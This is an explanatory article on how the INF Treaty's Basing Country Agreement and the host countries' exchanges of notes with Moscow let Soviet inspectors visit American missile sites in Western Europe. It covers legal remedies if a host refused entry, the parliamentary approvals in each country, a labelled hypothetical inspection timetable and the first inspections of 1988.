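The Soviet promise mattered because Moscow otherwise owed compliance with the protocol only to Washington. If a team had left its route to photograph a Belgian army depot, the Soviet Union would have broken a promise to Belgium as well as to the United States, and Belgium could have complained directly. The British version is slightly broader because it covers "the Soviet Union and its officials", while the Belgian one lists the government, inspectors and aircrew. The British wording would more easily cover an embassy official who had come to meet the aircraft. David Mellor told Parliament that the two British agreements were meant "to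 safeguard our sovereignty and security", according to Hansard.

Neither note repeats the inspection rules. Belgium's Council of State, which reviews draft laws, pointed out in May 1988 that the content of the Belgian–Soviet agreement depended on references to the treaty and its protocol, as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives recorded. These references kept the notes short, but a change to the protocol might also change what Belgium had promised Moscow. Washington's promise of a veto in Article VI(7) reduced that risk, but nothing in the notes required Moscow to consult Belgium.

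Under the last substantive clause, the notes did not "in any way affect the exclusive obligations" of the superpowers to each other, in the wording of the British version. This was what Belgium had wanted most, and the clause also kept Washington from using the notes to pass its treaty duties on to Belgium.

### If a host had refused entry

None of the agreements set out what should happen if a host turned a team away, for example if the Soviet Union announced a short-notice inspection in 1989 and the Belgian government refused to let its aircraft land in Brussels.

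Belgium had some lawful ways to refuse, but a change of mind by its cabinet was not one of them. It could object in advance to particular inspectors and hold back equipment unrelated to the treaty. Because it had consented only to inspections under Article XI, it could also object to an eleventh short-notice visit in the same year, or to a visit to a Belgian air base that the treaty didn't list. If a storm closed the airport, the protocol's rule on force majeure (events outside a government's control) would cancel the inspection, which would then not count against the Soviet Union's yearly quota.

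**Belgium and the United States.** Belgium would be in breach of the Basing Country Agreement, which required it to approve the flight and facilitate the inspection. Washington could demand a meeting within five days, but the agreement provides no further remedy, such as arbitration or a penalty. Under the general law of treaties, a country specially affected by a serious breach may suspend the agreement between itself and the offender. Suspension would not help Washington, because it would free Belgium from the duty Washington wanted it to perform. Washington's main leverage would be political, through NATO and its other dealings with Belgium.

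**The United States and the Soviet Union.** The United States would also be in breach, even though it had wanted the inspection to go ahead. The INF Treaty gave the Soviet Union the right to inspect in basing countries, and the protocol required the United States to ensure that the flight plan was approved and the team reached the site on time.

Force majeure looks like a weak defense for Washington. It could argue that it had no power to give orders to the Belgian government, and that Moscow had only "taken note" of the American assurances about the hosts and so knew that access depended on other governments. But the defense normally fails if a country has accepted the risk of the event, and Washington had given those assurances so that Moscow would rely on them. Moscow could also cite the clause in the Basing Country Agreement in which the United States described itself as fully responsible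 toward the Soviet Union, although it could not enforce that clause.

Moscow would have several remedies:

1. It could still carry out the inspection later, or cancel it without losing part of its quota, because the protocol allowed this after a delay.
2. It could take the dispute to the Special Verification Commission, the US–Soviet body that Article XIII of the treaty set up for questions of compliance. The commission had no power to impose a decision on either side.
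3. It could close some Soviet sites to American inspectors in response, if the breach was serious enough.
4. It could withdraw from the treaty with six months' notice under Article XV, if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

The timing of a refusal would matter to the inspectors as much as the remedy. Within an hour of the time for a team to name its site, the Americans had to stop missiles and launchers from leaving, and this freeze lasted until the team arrived. If Belgium stopped the team at the airport after it had named a site, the freeze would continue. But a team named its site only after landing, so if Belgium turned the aircraft back in the air, there would be no named site to freeze.

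The obligations between Belgium and the Soviet Union are the hardest to judge. Belgium could argue that it was a third party that had agreed only to help, and that the obligations belonged exclusively to the superpowers. The Soviet reply partly supports this argument, because it only "takes note" of Belgium's willingness to facilitate inspections.

The better reading is that Belgium would be in breach toward Moscow too, because it had offered to grant inspection rights in return for a promise, and Moscow had given that promise. The clause on exclusive obligations protects the superpowers' duties to each other and does not cancel the duty Belgium had accepted. Other hosts described the notes the same way. Mellor told Parliament in January 1988 that the British notes had "granted the Soviet Union the right to conduct inspections" at the two British bases (Hansard, 1988). The West German government's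 bill in the Bundestag treated the joint agreement and the coming notes together as the treaty basis for Soviet inspections.

But Moscow could do little to enforce this claim. The notes provide for no meetings, arbitration or sanctions, and Moscow couldn't retaliate by keeping out Belgian inspectors, because there were none. A court was also unlikely to help with any of these disputes. The Soviet Union had never accepted the International Court of Justice's general jurisdiction, and the United States had withdrawn its acceptance in the mid-1980s.

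In practice, Moscow would probably have gone to Washington, where it could threaten to shut out American inspectors. Belgium could expect to stay out of a dispute over a locked door at Florennes, because the Americans controlled the door, but not out of one over a closed airport. Under the agreements, the United States bore the consequences of a host's refusal but had no legal means of reversing it, so the arrangement depended on five allied governments continuing to want the treaty.

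### The Soviet agreement with East Germany and Czechoslovakia

The Soviet Union needed the same permission from East Germany and Czechoslovakia for American inspectors to visit its missile sites there. It signed an agreement with both countries in Berlin on 11 December 1987, the day the Western allies signed in Brussels. The Gesetzblatt der DDR published the text as *Abkommen zwischen der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik, der Union der Sozialistischen Sowjetrepubliken* (1989). The matching dates and nearly identical titles suggest that the superpowers had agreed on the general design beforehand.

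In the East, the United States was inspecting the Soviet Union, so it needed a direct promise from each host. It got these promises through exchanges of notes, which the White House described as identical to those between Moscow and the Western hosts. If they were identical, an American team turned away from East Germany would have had the same claim against the East German government as a Soviet team turned away from Belgium would have had against Belgium's, and neither team would have had a remedy.

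The Western joint agreement ended after thirteen years, but the Eastern one remained in force for as long as inspections under the treaty continued on the hosts' territory, according to the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). If the superpowers had extended the inspections, the Eastern hosts' agreement with Moscow would have continued automatically, while the Western hosts could have refused a new one or asked for something in return. However, if the American notes in the East were identical to the British and Belgian ones, they expired after thirteen years, and Washington would have needed new promises there too.

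The two agreements also had smaller differences in form. The Eastern agreement had three originals instead of one, each in German, Russian and Czech, and all three language versions were equally binding. The Dutch government published the Western text on 18 January 1988, before its parliament had voted on it. East Germany published the Eastern one on 22 February 1989, almost nine months after it took effect.

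Moscow had much less reason than Washington to worry that a host might refuse an inspection. In theory, East Germany could obstruct one just as Belgium could, but more than 300,000 Soviet troops were stationed there in 1987.

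## How did national law make room for the inspectors?

The six governments signed the Basing Country Agreement on 11 December 1987. Under Article VII, each had to approve it by its own constitutional procedures and notify the others before it could take effect. It would then enter into force on the same day as the INF Treaty, which turned out to be 1 June 1988. The five European countries therefore had less than six months to prepare their laws for Soviet inspectors.

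Each host had to bind itself to the agreement and ensure that its police, customs officers and courts would honor it, above all the inspectors' immunity. The Dutch parliament could do both in a single act, because Dutch courts apply approved and published treaties directly. The British government can bind the country to a treaty without a parliamentary vote, but British courts do not apply the treaty until a statute gives it effect. The British Parliament therefore had to vote on the inspectors' immunities but not on the agreement itself.

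| Country | Notes with Moscow | Legislation | Date of legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 18 December 1987 | One act approving the agreement and the notes | 7 April 1988 |
| United Kingdom | 21 December 1987 | An act on immunities, then an order for Soviet inspectors | Act 9 February 1988; Parliament approved the order in April |
| Belgium | 19 February 1988 | A bill to approve the agreement and the notes | Reached the Chamber on 14 June 1988 |
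| West Germany | 4 May 1988 | An act on the agreement, then a regulation on inspections | 29 April and 30 May 1988 |
| Italy | Uncertain | Probably a law under Article 80 of the constitution | Uncertain |

### A British bill for a different agreement

When the superpowers signed the INF Treaty, the British government already had a bill in Parliament that it could use for the Soviet inspectors. Ministers had drafted it for the Stockholm Document, a 1986 agreement in which 35 countries promised to announce large military exercises in Europe and to let foreign officers observe and inspect them. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, each by up to four inspectors for up to 48 hours. But the participants had promised to give inspectors and observers the immunities of diplomats, and Britain needed a statute to grant them.

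The foreign secretary, Geoffrey Howe, opened the main Commons debate on the bill on 22 October 1987. He said the government was also using the bill to prepare for later treaties (Hansard, 1987). Clause 1(2) let ministers extend the immunities by Order in Council, a form of secondary legislation that the monarch makes on their advice. Howe gave the INF agreement, which the superpowers were still negotiating, as the obvious example.

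In committee, some members proposed amendments limiting the bill to the Stockholm Document, so that each later treaty would need its own act. They withdrew the amendments after discussions with the government. The *Arms Control and Disarmament (Privileges and Immunities) Act 1988* kept the power to cover later treaties by order, but an order could not grant more than the Diplomatic Privileges Act 1964 gave to diplomats, and both Houses had to approve a draft first. If anyone disputed an inspector's immunity in court, a certificate from the secretary of state would settle the facts.

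The act became law on 9 February 1988, and ministers put the draft order for Soviet inspectors before Parliament in March. The Lords approved it on 14 April, according to Hansard (1988). The Commons approved it on 26 April, after a debate that began at 10.15 pm and ran to the ninety-minute limit. Neither House held a counted vote.

The Conservative MP Eldon Griffiths supported the order but asked why the Commons should pass it before the US Senate had voted on the treaty. David Mellor, the Foreign Office minister, replied that there would be no time later, because the treaty would take effect as soon as Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow, and the order still had to go to the Privy Council. He said that if the Senate rejected the treaty, the House would have wasted an hour and a half (Hansard, 1988).

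### Texts that Parliament had not seen

The sharpest argument was about procedure. The Commons held its final debate on the bill on 10 December 1987, two days after the superpowers signed the treaty and the day before Britain signed the Basing Country Agreement. Members had neither text, and several were relying on that morning's newspapers.

Gerald Kaufman, Labour's foreign affairs spokesman, supported the bill but objected to granting powers under an inspection protocol "not one word of which is available to this House". He wanted the government to wait until after Christmas, arguing that nothing could happen before the Senate voted. He also complained that Moscow had learned about the missiles at Molesworth before the local member of Parliament. Mellor answered, according to Hansard (1987), that he had copies only as diplomatic telegrams and would release clean texts once they arrived.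 He said that the bill itself gave Soviet inspectors nothing and that members could debate the details when the order came before them.

Mellor was right about the law, but Kaufman had a point that the later debate would count for little. Parliament can normally accept or reject an order but not amend it, and by April Britain had signed both agreements. Much of the Commons debate on the order was about modernizing other nuclear weapons. The agreements themselves did not need a vote. Mellor had promised on 16 December to lay them before the House "in the usual way" (Hansard (1987)). By British custom, this gave members 21 sitting days to raise objections before ratification.

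Lord Kennet, an opposition peer who had read the whole set of agreements, made a more detailed attack. He supported the treaty, but on 14 January 1988 he told the Lords that Washington had handed Britain a "sealed envelope" of Soviet-American procedures, and that some of them infringed British sovereignty.

Kennet's main example was customs. In the Inspection Protocol, the United States promised the Soviet Union that the host countries would admit inspection equipment free of duty. Kennet thought it unacceptable for one government to promise what another's customs officers would do. He made the same complaint about immunity, because the protocol let the Soviet Union decide when to waive it for inspectors in Britain. Lord Glenarthur, the minister, replied that Britain had agreed to both provisions in the Basing Country Agreement, according to Hansard (1988). That seems a sufficient answer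 in law, since Britain had separately agreed to do what the United States promised. Kennet's complaint is stronger as a description of the politics, because Britain signed its part three days after the United States and the Soviet Union had settled theirs.

Article IV(7) of the Basing Country Agreement, printed in the Tractatenblad, gave every Western host the right to examine each item of the Soviet team's equipment jointly with the Americans. Anything unrelated to the inspection stayed locked up at the airport until the team left. Kennet had misread the texts when he said that American escorts would examine the equipment for spying devices while Britain would "know nothing about it", and that East Germany and Czechoslovakia had obtained a better deal because their officials would take part in the checks. Glenarthur didn't cite the clause, and assured Kennet only that the escorts would examine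 the equipment and would always include British personnel.

Kennet's remaining objection was harder to dismiss. Only Americans would watch the Soviet Union destroy missiles that threatened Western Europe and could not reach the United States, so Britain would have to rely on what Washington told it. Glenarthur answered in April that the missiles belonged to the two superpowers and that inspectors from all seven basing countries would complicate matters for no benefit. Kennet replied that he had asked for a single person, designated by NATO, to go with the American team. The debate ended there, and Glenarthur's answer doesn't really address that request. The practical obstacle was probably the one that Lord Mayhew, who sympathized with Kennet, had raised in January. A treaty that admitted other NATO inspectors would presumably have to admit other Warsaw Pact inspectors to American sites, and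 the Senate might then reject it.

Mellor described the legal position more favorably, as "triangular", because Britain would have a direct promise from Moscow as well as its agreement with Washington. Jeremy Corbyn, then a Labour backbencher, raised a different question of sovereignty about the order. He said Britain had to grant these immunities only because it had American bases, and he asked how British officials could inspect those bases.

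### Spies among the inspectors

Members of Parliament disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would send intelligence officers. James Hill, a Conservative, said in December that the inspectors would probably also be members of the KGB, the Soviet security service. John Farr, another Conservative, thought Moscow was unlikely to send "unpleasant people" under cover of the inspections when relations were so good. Mellor answered worries like Hill's by saying that Britain could refuse an unsuitable inspector. He called this veto one of the key protections of British sovereignty and said the government would not hesitate to use it.

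The veto was narrower than that suggests. In April, Michael McNair-Wilson, whose constituency included Greenham Common, asked what would happen if another NATO country had expelled an inspector for spying. Mellor replied that Moscow had to remove anyone to whom Britain or the United States objected. But Britain could object to a name on the list only because of crimes or expulsions in Britain or the United States. If West Germany had expelled the inspector, its own objection would have kept him out of Britain too. But France was not a host, so if it had expelled him, none of the five hosts could have objected unless he also had a record with one of them or with the United States. This was a real possibility, because France had expelled 47 Soviet officials in 1983.

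The limit also had an advantage, because a host that had to point to a conviction or an expulsion could not easily join in a round of retaliation. Harry Cohen, a Labour member, feared that if Britain expelled Soviet inspectors, Moscow might expel American ones in return, as governments do with diplomats, and that verification would suffer. Mellor agreed that Britain should avoid this.

Once the inspectors had arrived, British officials could check their equipment but could not search them. Tam Dalyell, another Labour member, noticed that the order forbade the inspectors to bring in prohibited goods and asked how anyone would enforce this. Mellor said that there was "no power of search", because the inspectors had in effect temporary diplomatic status.

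The main protection against spying was therefore control over where the inspectors went. Mellor said that they would see only the two bases, the airfield and the route between them, with British and American escorts throughout. George Robertson, for Labour, had found a rule in the protocol that let inspectors travel up to 50 kilometers from a site for leisure, and he teased the government about Red Army officers visiting the pubs of southern England. Mellor admitted that he had not known of the rule but said, correctly, that it applied only to continuous monitoring. It therefore never applied in Western Europe.

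### The Dutch, German and Italian approvals

The Netherlands had the simplest procedure. Its constitution requires the States-General, the Dutch parliament, to approve a treaty before it can bind the kingdom. The government exchanged notes with Moscow in The Hague a week after the Brussels signing, according to the Tractatenblad's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden* (1988). It then submitted the texts of the Basing Country Agreement and the notes to parliament for approval in one bill, which became the Act of 7 April 1988. Article 1 deals with the agreement (Tractatenblad), and Article 2 approves the notes. Foreign minister Hans van den Broek and defense minister Wim van Eekelen countersigned the act. The lower house's debate fills twenty pages of the official record (Tractatenblad, 1988).

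West Germany split the work between an act and a regulation. Its constitution, the Basic Law, requires a federal act for treaties that regulate the country's political relations or concern matters of federal legislation. The act on the Basing Country Agreement is dated 29 April 1988, five days before Bonn exchanged its notes with Moscow. The government issued a regulation on inspections under the INF Treaty on 30 May, two days before the treaty took effect (Gesetzblatt der DDR). A German government can issue such a regulation only if a statute authorizes it, so the April act presumably did. This let Bonn finish its exchange with Moscow without going back to parliament, much as the British order-making power had let London use a bill older than the treaty.

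The official gazettes give the dates of these laws but not the votes or objections, so the British debates are much more informative.

Italy's approval is the least certain of the five. Article 80 of the Italian constitution requires parliament to pass a law authorizing ratification of any treaty that is political or changes Italian legislation. The agreement probably met both tests, since it concerned nuclear arms control and limited what Italian courts could do. The agreement's entry into force suggests that Rome gave notice of approval by 1 June 1988, but Belgium's example shows that a government could give notice before its parliament had voted. The date of any authorizing law should be in the Gazzetta Ufficiale, which publishes Italian laws.

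### Belgium's late bill

Belgium's parliament received the approval bill two weeks after the agreement had supposedly entered into force. The foreign minister asked the Council of State for its opinion on 7 April 1988, the day the Dutch act became law. The Council answered on 30 May, and the bill reached the Chamber of Representatives on 14 June. Politics probably explains much of the delay. Belgium held a general election two days after the Brussels signing, and its parties didn't form a new government until May.

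Under Article VII, the agreement could take effect only after every party had given notice of its approval. Yet the Dutch government's treaty database gives 1 June 1988 as the date of entry into force, before Belgium's parliament had voted. Either Belgium gave notice before the vote, or the others went ahead without Belgium's notice. The bill and the memorandum that ministers attached to it don't mention the problem or set out any interim arrangement.

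Both the Chamber and the Senate had to pass the bill, and the first Soviet teams could arrive from 1 July. The bill's opening papers don't give a date of passage, so it is unclear whether it had passed by the first inspection. If it hadn't, the inspectors probably entered on the government's own authority. Ministers did not need a new law to issue visas, clear an aircraft or ask the police to let a convoy through. Belgium would also have found it hard to justify turning a team away because its own approval procedure was unfinished. If it had given notice of approval, it would normally have been bound by the agreement under international law, unless the breach of its constitutional rules was obvious to the other governments.

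The inspectors' immunity was the weak point because, under Article 68 of the Belgian constitution at the time, treaties that could burden the state or bind individual Belgians had no effect until parliament approved them. If a Soviet inspector had injured a cyclist near Florennes in July, the agreement would have barred the cyclist from suing him, but a Belgian court might still have heard the claim if parliament had not yet approved the agreement.

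The Council of State advised that, even after a vote in parliament, the agreements could bind individual Belgians only once the state had published them. It cited a 1953 judgment of the Court of Cassation, Belgium's highest ordinary court. Publishing only the two agreements would still have left Belgians unable to learn what the inspectors were allowed to do, because both relied on a US–Soviet treaty that Belgium had not signed and never would.

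The Council therefore wanted three further steps, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives:

1. The parliamentary papers should include the treaty texts to which the agreements referred.
2. The official gazette, the Moniteur belge, should print Article XI of the INF Treaty and the Inspection Protocol's annex on immunities alongside the agreements.
3. The gazette should also announce that the superpowers had exchanged their ratifications, because the Belgian agreements depended on that event.

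The minister's representative agreed to the publication of Article XI and the annex. The Council was defending citizens' right to see the texts before losing a legal claim. Kaufman had a similar concern in London, but for legislators who had to vote on the texts.

### What the US Senate voted on

The Senate approved the INF Treaty on 27 May 1988. The vote was 93 to 5, according to the encyclopedia article *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The Senate did not vote on the Basing Country Agreement, which Reagan had sent to senators for their information only. He was therefore treating it as an executive agreement, which a president can conclude without the two-thirds Senate majority that a treaty needs.

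This was a reasonable choice, because most of the agreement's duties fell on the hosts. But Article VI(7) of the agreement also contained the hosts' veto, so Reagan gave five foreign governments a say over future amendments to the treaty without asking the Senate. The Senate would still have had to approve any amendment the hosts accepted.

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had all legislated before the Senate acted, so they risked having to legislate again if senators insisted on different inspection rules. Denzil Davies, Labour's defense spokesman, had warned in December against Senate amendments that added unrelated matters to the treaty. The Senate approved the treaty, and Reagan and Gorbachev exchanged the ratification documents in Moscow on 1 June.

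## How did one inspection in Western Europe run, hour by hour?

The schedule below shows how a short-notice Soviet inspection to count the missiles at Florennes could have run in 1989. It is invented, but it stays within every limit in the Inspection Protocol and the Basing Country Agreement, both of which are printed in full in the Tractatenblad. It assumes a direct flight from Moscow of three and a half hours and a two-hour drive from Brussels airport. All times are in Belgian time.

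| Time | Soviet Union | United States | Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:00 | Gives notice, at least 16 hours before landing | Confirms receipt within an hour and tells Belgium at once | Learns that a team is coming |
| Monday 22:30 | Sends its flight plan, at least 6 hours before takeoff | Forwards the plan and must secure approval 3 hours before takeoff | Approves the flight within 90 minutes |
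| Tuesday 08:00 | Team lands in Brussels | Escorts meet the team and examine its equipment | Speeds the team through customs and may join the examination |
| Tuesday 12:00 | Names Florennes, 4 to 24 hours after the expected landing time | Learns the site | May hear it from a Belgian escort |
| Tuesday 13:00 | Waits at the airport | Has stopped missiles and launchers from leaving Florennes, within an hour of the naming | Has no task yet |
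| Tuesday 18:00 | Prepares to leave | Tells Belgium the site, at least an hour before departure | Clears the way and sets the route |
| Tuesday 21:00 | Team reaches Florennes | Has met the nine-hour limit for getting it there | Has helped to meet that limit |
| Tuesday 22:00 | Starts inspecting | Has finished the briefing, within an hour | May have an official in the escort |
| Wednesday 22:00 | Stops after 24 hours | May agree to up to 8 more hours | Hears at once if the team asks for more time |
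| Thursday 02:00 | Has handed over its report | Has signed the report, within 4 hours of the inspection's end | Learns that the inspection is over |
| Early Friday | Leaves, within 24 hours | Escorts the team until departure | May ask Washington for a briefing |

If the Soviet team waited the full 24 hours to name a site and later got its eight-hour extension, it could spend about four days in Belgium.

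### Before the aircraft landed

The notice traveled between two Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the State Department and the other in the Soviet defense ministry in Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed in September 1987 to create the centers for exchanging military notifications. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993), a history of the American agency that ran the inspections, describes more than three dozen standard message formats and a satellite link that could carry text and graphics.

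The first message gave the airport, the expected landing time, the names of the inspectors and aircrew, and the hour at which the team would name the site it would inspect. Belgium did not receive this message directly, so Washington forwarded it through a separate channel that each host country had to keep open around the clock. Hosts could also use this channel to send urgent questions to the American notification office, which had to acknowledge them immediately.

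Sixteen hours left little time for diplomatic paperwork, so the hosts did most of their work in advance. Harahan notes that a special flight into the Soviet Union usually took up to 30 days to clear. The hosts issued visas valid for at least two years to everyone on the approved lists, gave Soviet inspection aircraft a standing clearance number, and fixed the international air routes they would use. They then had only the individual flight plan to approve. Belgium had 90 minutes to do this, half of the three hours between the Soviet and American deadlines, and the rest was left for passing messages. Belgium could change the route, but the agreement gave it no general right to refuse.

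A host could also move its point of entry to another airport by giving Washington six months' notice. The change took effect five months after Washington notified Moscow, so Washington had a month to pass the notice on.

### At the airport

The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA), set up by the United States in January 1988, had a field office in Frankfurt that could send escorts to all five countries. The escorts met the aircraft with a Soviet diplomat accredited to the host country, who was responsible for looking after the aircrew. At least two of the ten inspectors had to speak English, the language of the inspected party. None had to speak Dutch, French or Italian, which is one practical reason for a host to want its own official in the escort.

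The escorts then examined the team's equipment in front of the inspectors, and officials from the host country could take part. The escorts did this on every visit and had to finish before the team left the airport. Between visits, the Soviet equipment could stay at the airport in tamper-proof containers, in a storeroom that could be opened only when representatives of both superpowers were present.

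There wasn't much to examine. The superpowers settled the permitted list in a memorandum of December 1989, having worked until then under provisional rules. According to Harahan, a Soviet team could bring:

- three measuring tapes, a flashlight, a compass and a tamper-indicating seal for each inspector
- four portable scales, two Polaroid camera sets and one radiation detector for the team

A customs officer could check a tape measure at a glance, but checking the radiation detector would have taken more expertise, and the host country probably had to rely on the Americans for that.

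### How late the host learned the site

At the airport, the team leader gave the escorts the site's name and map coordinates. Under the Basing Country Agreement, Washington then had to notify the host country at least one hour before the team set off. In the schedule above, that deadline was 18:00, six hours after the Americans learned the site and five hours after they had to stop missiles from leaving the base.

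In practice Belgium would probably have known much sooner. An official it had nominated to the escort might have been present when the Soviet team leader made the announcement. The Americans also had good reason to tell Belgium at once, because they needed its help with the journey and the nine hours ran from the announcement, regardless of when Belgium heard about it.

Surprise depended mainly on the Soviet team not naming the site until after it had landed. The Americans ran the base, so any hidden missile would have been theirs, and they learned the site before Belgium did. They could therefore have learned nothing new from a later leak by a Belgian ministry. If Moscow had needed, before takeoff, Belgium's permission for Florennes in particular, Belgium might well have told Washington, its ally. The hosts' general consent avoided this problem by letting Belgium clear the aircraft and its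 passengers without knowing where they were going.

This worked much better in some countries than in others. The first message named the airport and therefore the country, and Italy and the Netherlands each had only one listed site. If the notice named Schiphol airport, the site had to be Woensdrecht, so the Americans could work out the destination at least 20 hours before the team announced it. For Frankfurt, they would have had to guess among six sites. Twenty hours is long enough to drive a hidden launcher off a base, although the driver would have had to use public roads in a country where many people were curious about missiles. The protocol's timing rules were the same everywhere and don't seem to compensate for this difference.

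### The journey

The United States had to take the Soviet team to the site, and it consulted the host country about whether to go by road or air. The host chose the route, so Belgium could keep a Soviet convoy away from its own barracks as long as the team still arrived on time. If the team flew to the site, the American crew could include people from the host country. Harahan writes that the US Air Force's transport command helped carry Soviet teams between airports and missile sites in Europe.

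Britain was unusual because its point of entry, RAF Greenham Common, was also one of the two British bases on the list. A Soviet team could land at the base it meant to inspect but still had to wait at least four hours before naming it.

### What the inspectors could examine

At an active base, the Americans first gave the team leader a count of the missiles, launchers and related items present and a diagram of their locations. People from the base joined the escort. The inspectors could split into groups of at least two, patrol the perimeter and guard the exits. From then on, no vehicle big enough to carry a banned item could leave without being inspected.

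Most of the limits depended on size. Inspectors could look inside buildings, vehicles and containers, and under covers, if the space or object was at least as large as the treaty items they were looking for. This kept them out of filing cabinets and safes, where a base might keep secrets but could not keep a cruise missile. The main rules, from the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the protocol, were:

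| Object | What inspectors could do |
|---|---|
| A missile or launcher covered by the treaty | Look at the outside and measure it |
| A container declared to hold one missile | Look at the outside and measure it, to confirm that it could not hold two |
| A container large enough for a missile but declared not to hold one | Weigh it or look inside |
| A building or container too small for a missile or launcher | Look at the outside and measure it |
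| A large enclosed room | Look in from the entrance, and go no further if that showed it held no missile or launcher |

An inspector could not open a missile or examine its insides. The radiation detector was for launch canisters that supposedly held a type of missile the treaty allowed. It was useful mainly to American teams in the Soviet Union, who had to check that a canister declared to hold a single-warhead SS-25 did not hold a three-warhead SS-20.

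At a closed base, there were no declared missiles to count. The Americans took measurements when the inspectors asked, and they had to show that any large covered object was not a missile, for example by lifting part of the cover.

Soviet inspectors brought the cameras but were not allowed to use them. If something was unclear, they first asked the escort to explain it. If the explanation of an object or building didn't satisfy them, they could request a photograph, which an American took with the Soviet camera. The camera produced instant prints, so each side kept a copy and knew what the picture showed.

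Inspectors had to avoid disrupting the base's work and stay within the boundary drawn in the treaty's documents. They also had to keep what they learned confidential unless their own government allowed them to disclose it. This protected the base from publicity, but the inspectors could still report what they learned to Moscow.

Throughout the inspection, the team could telephone the Soviet embassy in the host country. The Americans supplied the telephone, and the host had to help them get a line if they needed one. This let the team get advice during a dispute, though the escorts were nearby and the inspectors had good reason to assume the line was tapped.

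Twenty-four hours seems to have been enough for an inspection. An American team that visited an SS-20 base in Byelorussia in July 1988 finished in about eight hours, under largely the same timetable. According to Harahan, neither side extended a short-notice inspection during the treaty's first three years.

### Who judged compliance

The team leader had two hours after the inspection to give the escort a written report in English and Russian. The report had to be factual. It listed the missiles, launchers and support equipment the team had seen, along with any measurements, and included the site diagram and photographs. The Americans could add comments. The team leader and one of the escorts signed the report, and each superpower kept a copy.

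Inspectors reported what they found, and Moscow decided whether the United States had broken the treaty, drawing also on satellites and other sources. If inspectors counted one launcher too many, they recorded it. They put any question they could not settle on the spot in the report, with the explanations and the photograph. Moscow could then drop the matter or raise it in the Special Verification Commission, where only the United States and the Soviet Union were represented.

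Belgium had no part in that decision and no right to a copy of the report. It was entitled only to a briefing from Washington, if it asked for one. The best reason to include a Belgian in the escort was probably that he could give his government a second account of any dispute at Florennes, since Washington would be a party to it.

### Departure and costs

After a short-notice inspection, the team had to return to the airport where it had landed and leave on its own aircraft. A baseline or close-out team could go straight to another site, but Washington had to tell the host the next destination at least an hour before the team moved. The Soviet Union could run no more than two short-notice inspections at once worldwide, one at an active site and one at a former site, so a host would rarely have had two such teams at the same time.

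The United States paid for nearly everything on the ground except fuel and servicing for the Soviet aircraft. It also had to park and guard the aircraft. The Soviet Union had to pay for its inspectors' stay only under continuous monitoring, which didn't take place in Western Europe. Neither text mentions the wages of the host country's police, customs officers and escorts, so each host presumably paid them.

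## What happened at the sites between 1988 and 2001?

Soviet inspectors visited all twelve American missile sites in Western Europe, and neither the American nor the German accounts mention a host country turning a team away. The first European inspections took place at two West German bases on 4 July 1988. By the summer of 1991 the inspectors had confirmed the closure of every site, and short-notice visits continued until 2001.

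Most of the detail about the first three years comes from a book by Harahan, who was OSIA's historian, which the Federation of American Scientists has put online in sections. The book is much better on what American officers did than on what Belgian or Italian officials did.

### Rehearsing with Americans in the Soviet role

Colonel John Fer and Lieutenant Colonel Scott Lang set up OSIA's European field office at Rhein-Main Air Base in Frankfurt in February and March 1988. Soviet teams could arrive from 1 July, so they had about four months to prepare for a procedure nobody had used before.

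OSIA decided to hold mock inspections at all 31 American sites, including the twelve in Western Europe. Two of its colonels wanted to postpone them, partly because several team leaders were unavailable. The agency's director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, refused, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Briefings, Testimony, Decisions*. The exercise began at Greenham Common on 7 April and ended some weeks later at Comiso, in Sicily. The Americans who played the Soviet team spoke Russian, worked from the treaty's site diagrams and usually inspected the whole site twice.

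The rehearsals helped the bases identify ordinary objects that might cause trouble. In *Mock inspections helping INF sites prepare for visits by Soviet teams*, Vinch (1988) reported an OSIA official's example of a work trailer parked near an area open to inspection. The escorts would have to open the trailer if it was big enough to hold a treaty item, even though the base staff might know it was harmless.

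In early June, OSIA tested Fer's office once more by simulating the arrival of a Soviet team without warning. The American forces' newspaper *European Stars and Stripes* described the drill on 1 July, on the page that opens with Tarrant's *F-16 engine would have been replaced* (1988).

The host governments also had to prepare. Richter writes that they created new units in their armed forces and in their defense and foreign ministries.

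The hosts also had to agree with the Americans on what an escort was. In *The INF Treaty*, a talk he gave about a year into the inspections, Lajoie said that the Dutch, Belgians, Germans, British and Italians each interpreted "full escort" slightly differently. OSIA needed a procedure its teams could follow everywhere, but it also had to respect the hosts' concerns about sovereignty, so it settled for an approach that was consistent without being identical in every country. Lajoie didn't explain how the interpretations differed, and he described no other disagreement with the hosts. He called the results in Europe "smooth indeed", though he was assessing his own agency's work.

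West Germany also served as a transit point for American inspectors bound for the Soviet Union, who assembled at Rhein-Main, collected their equipment and flew on to Moscow. The US Air Force flew 54 missions on that route in the first 60 days, according to Richter. Japan had no missile sites under the treaty, but it let OSIA use Yokota Air Base near Tokyo in the same way for flights to Siberia.

### The first summer

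The first Soviet inspectors landed in California on 1 July 1988. On 4 July, Soviet teams began inspecting the cruise missile base at Wüschheim and the Pershing II base at Schwäbisch Gmünd, both in West Germany. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Team in W. Germany* describes a 19-member team flying into Rhein-Main, where its leader, Vladimir Akimenkov, told reporters the treaty was a milestone in Soviet-American relations.

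In the first week, American teams visited 16 Soviet bases and Soviet teams visited seven American ones, two of them in West Germany. Lajoie said there had been no substantive difficulties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviet Missile Inspectors*. In case inspectors looked at more than missiles, American bases hid their computer consoles under tarpaulins and Soviet bases covered the dials in their launch control centers with butcher paper.

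The first British inspections probably took place on 19–22 July 1988, though the sources disagree about the month. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988) reported on 20 July that twenty Soviet inspectors had landed at Greenham Common to start counting cruise missiles. In Hansard (1990), Archie Hamilton, a British defense minister, dates the baseline inspections at Greenham Common and Molesworth to 19–22 August. He probably meant July, because the newspaper could hardly have reported the landing a month early, and an arrival on 19 July would fit both its report and the days he gave. Twenty inspectors would also make two full teams, one for each base.

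Vyacheslav Lebedev, who was on that flight, said the inspections so far had shown that both countries were strictly carrying out the treaty. By the end of July the Soviet side had made 13 inspections in the United States and Western Europe. By 18 August it had checked 26 of the 31 American sites, and it finished the rest before the baseline period closed on 29 August.

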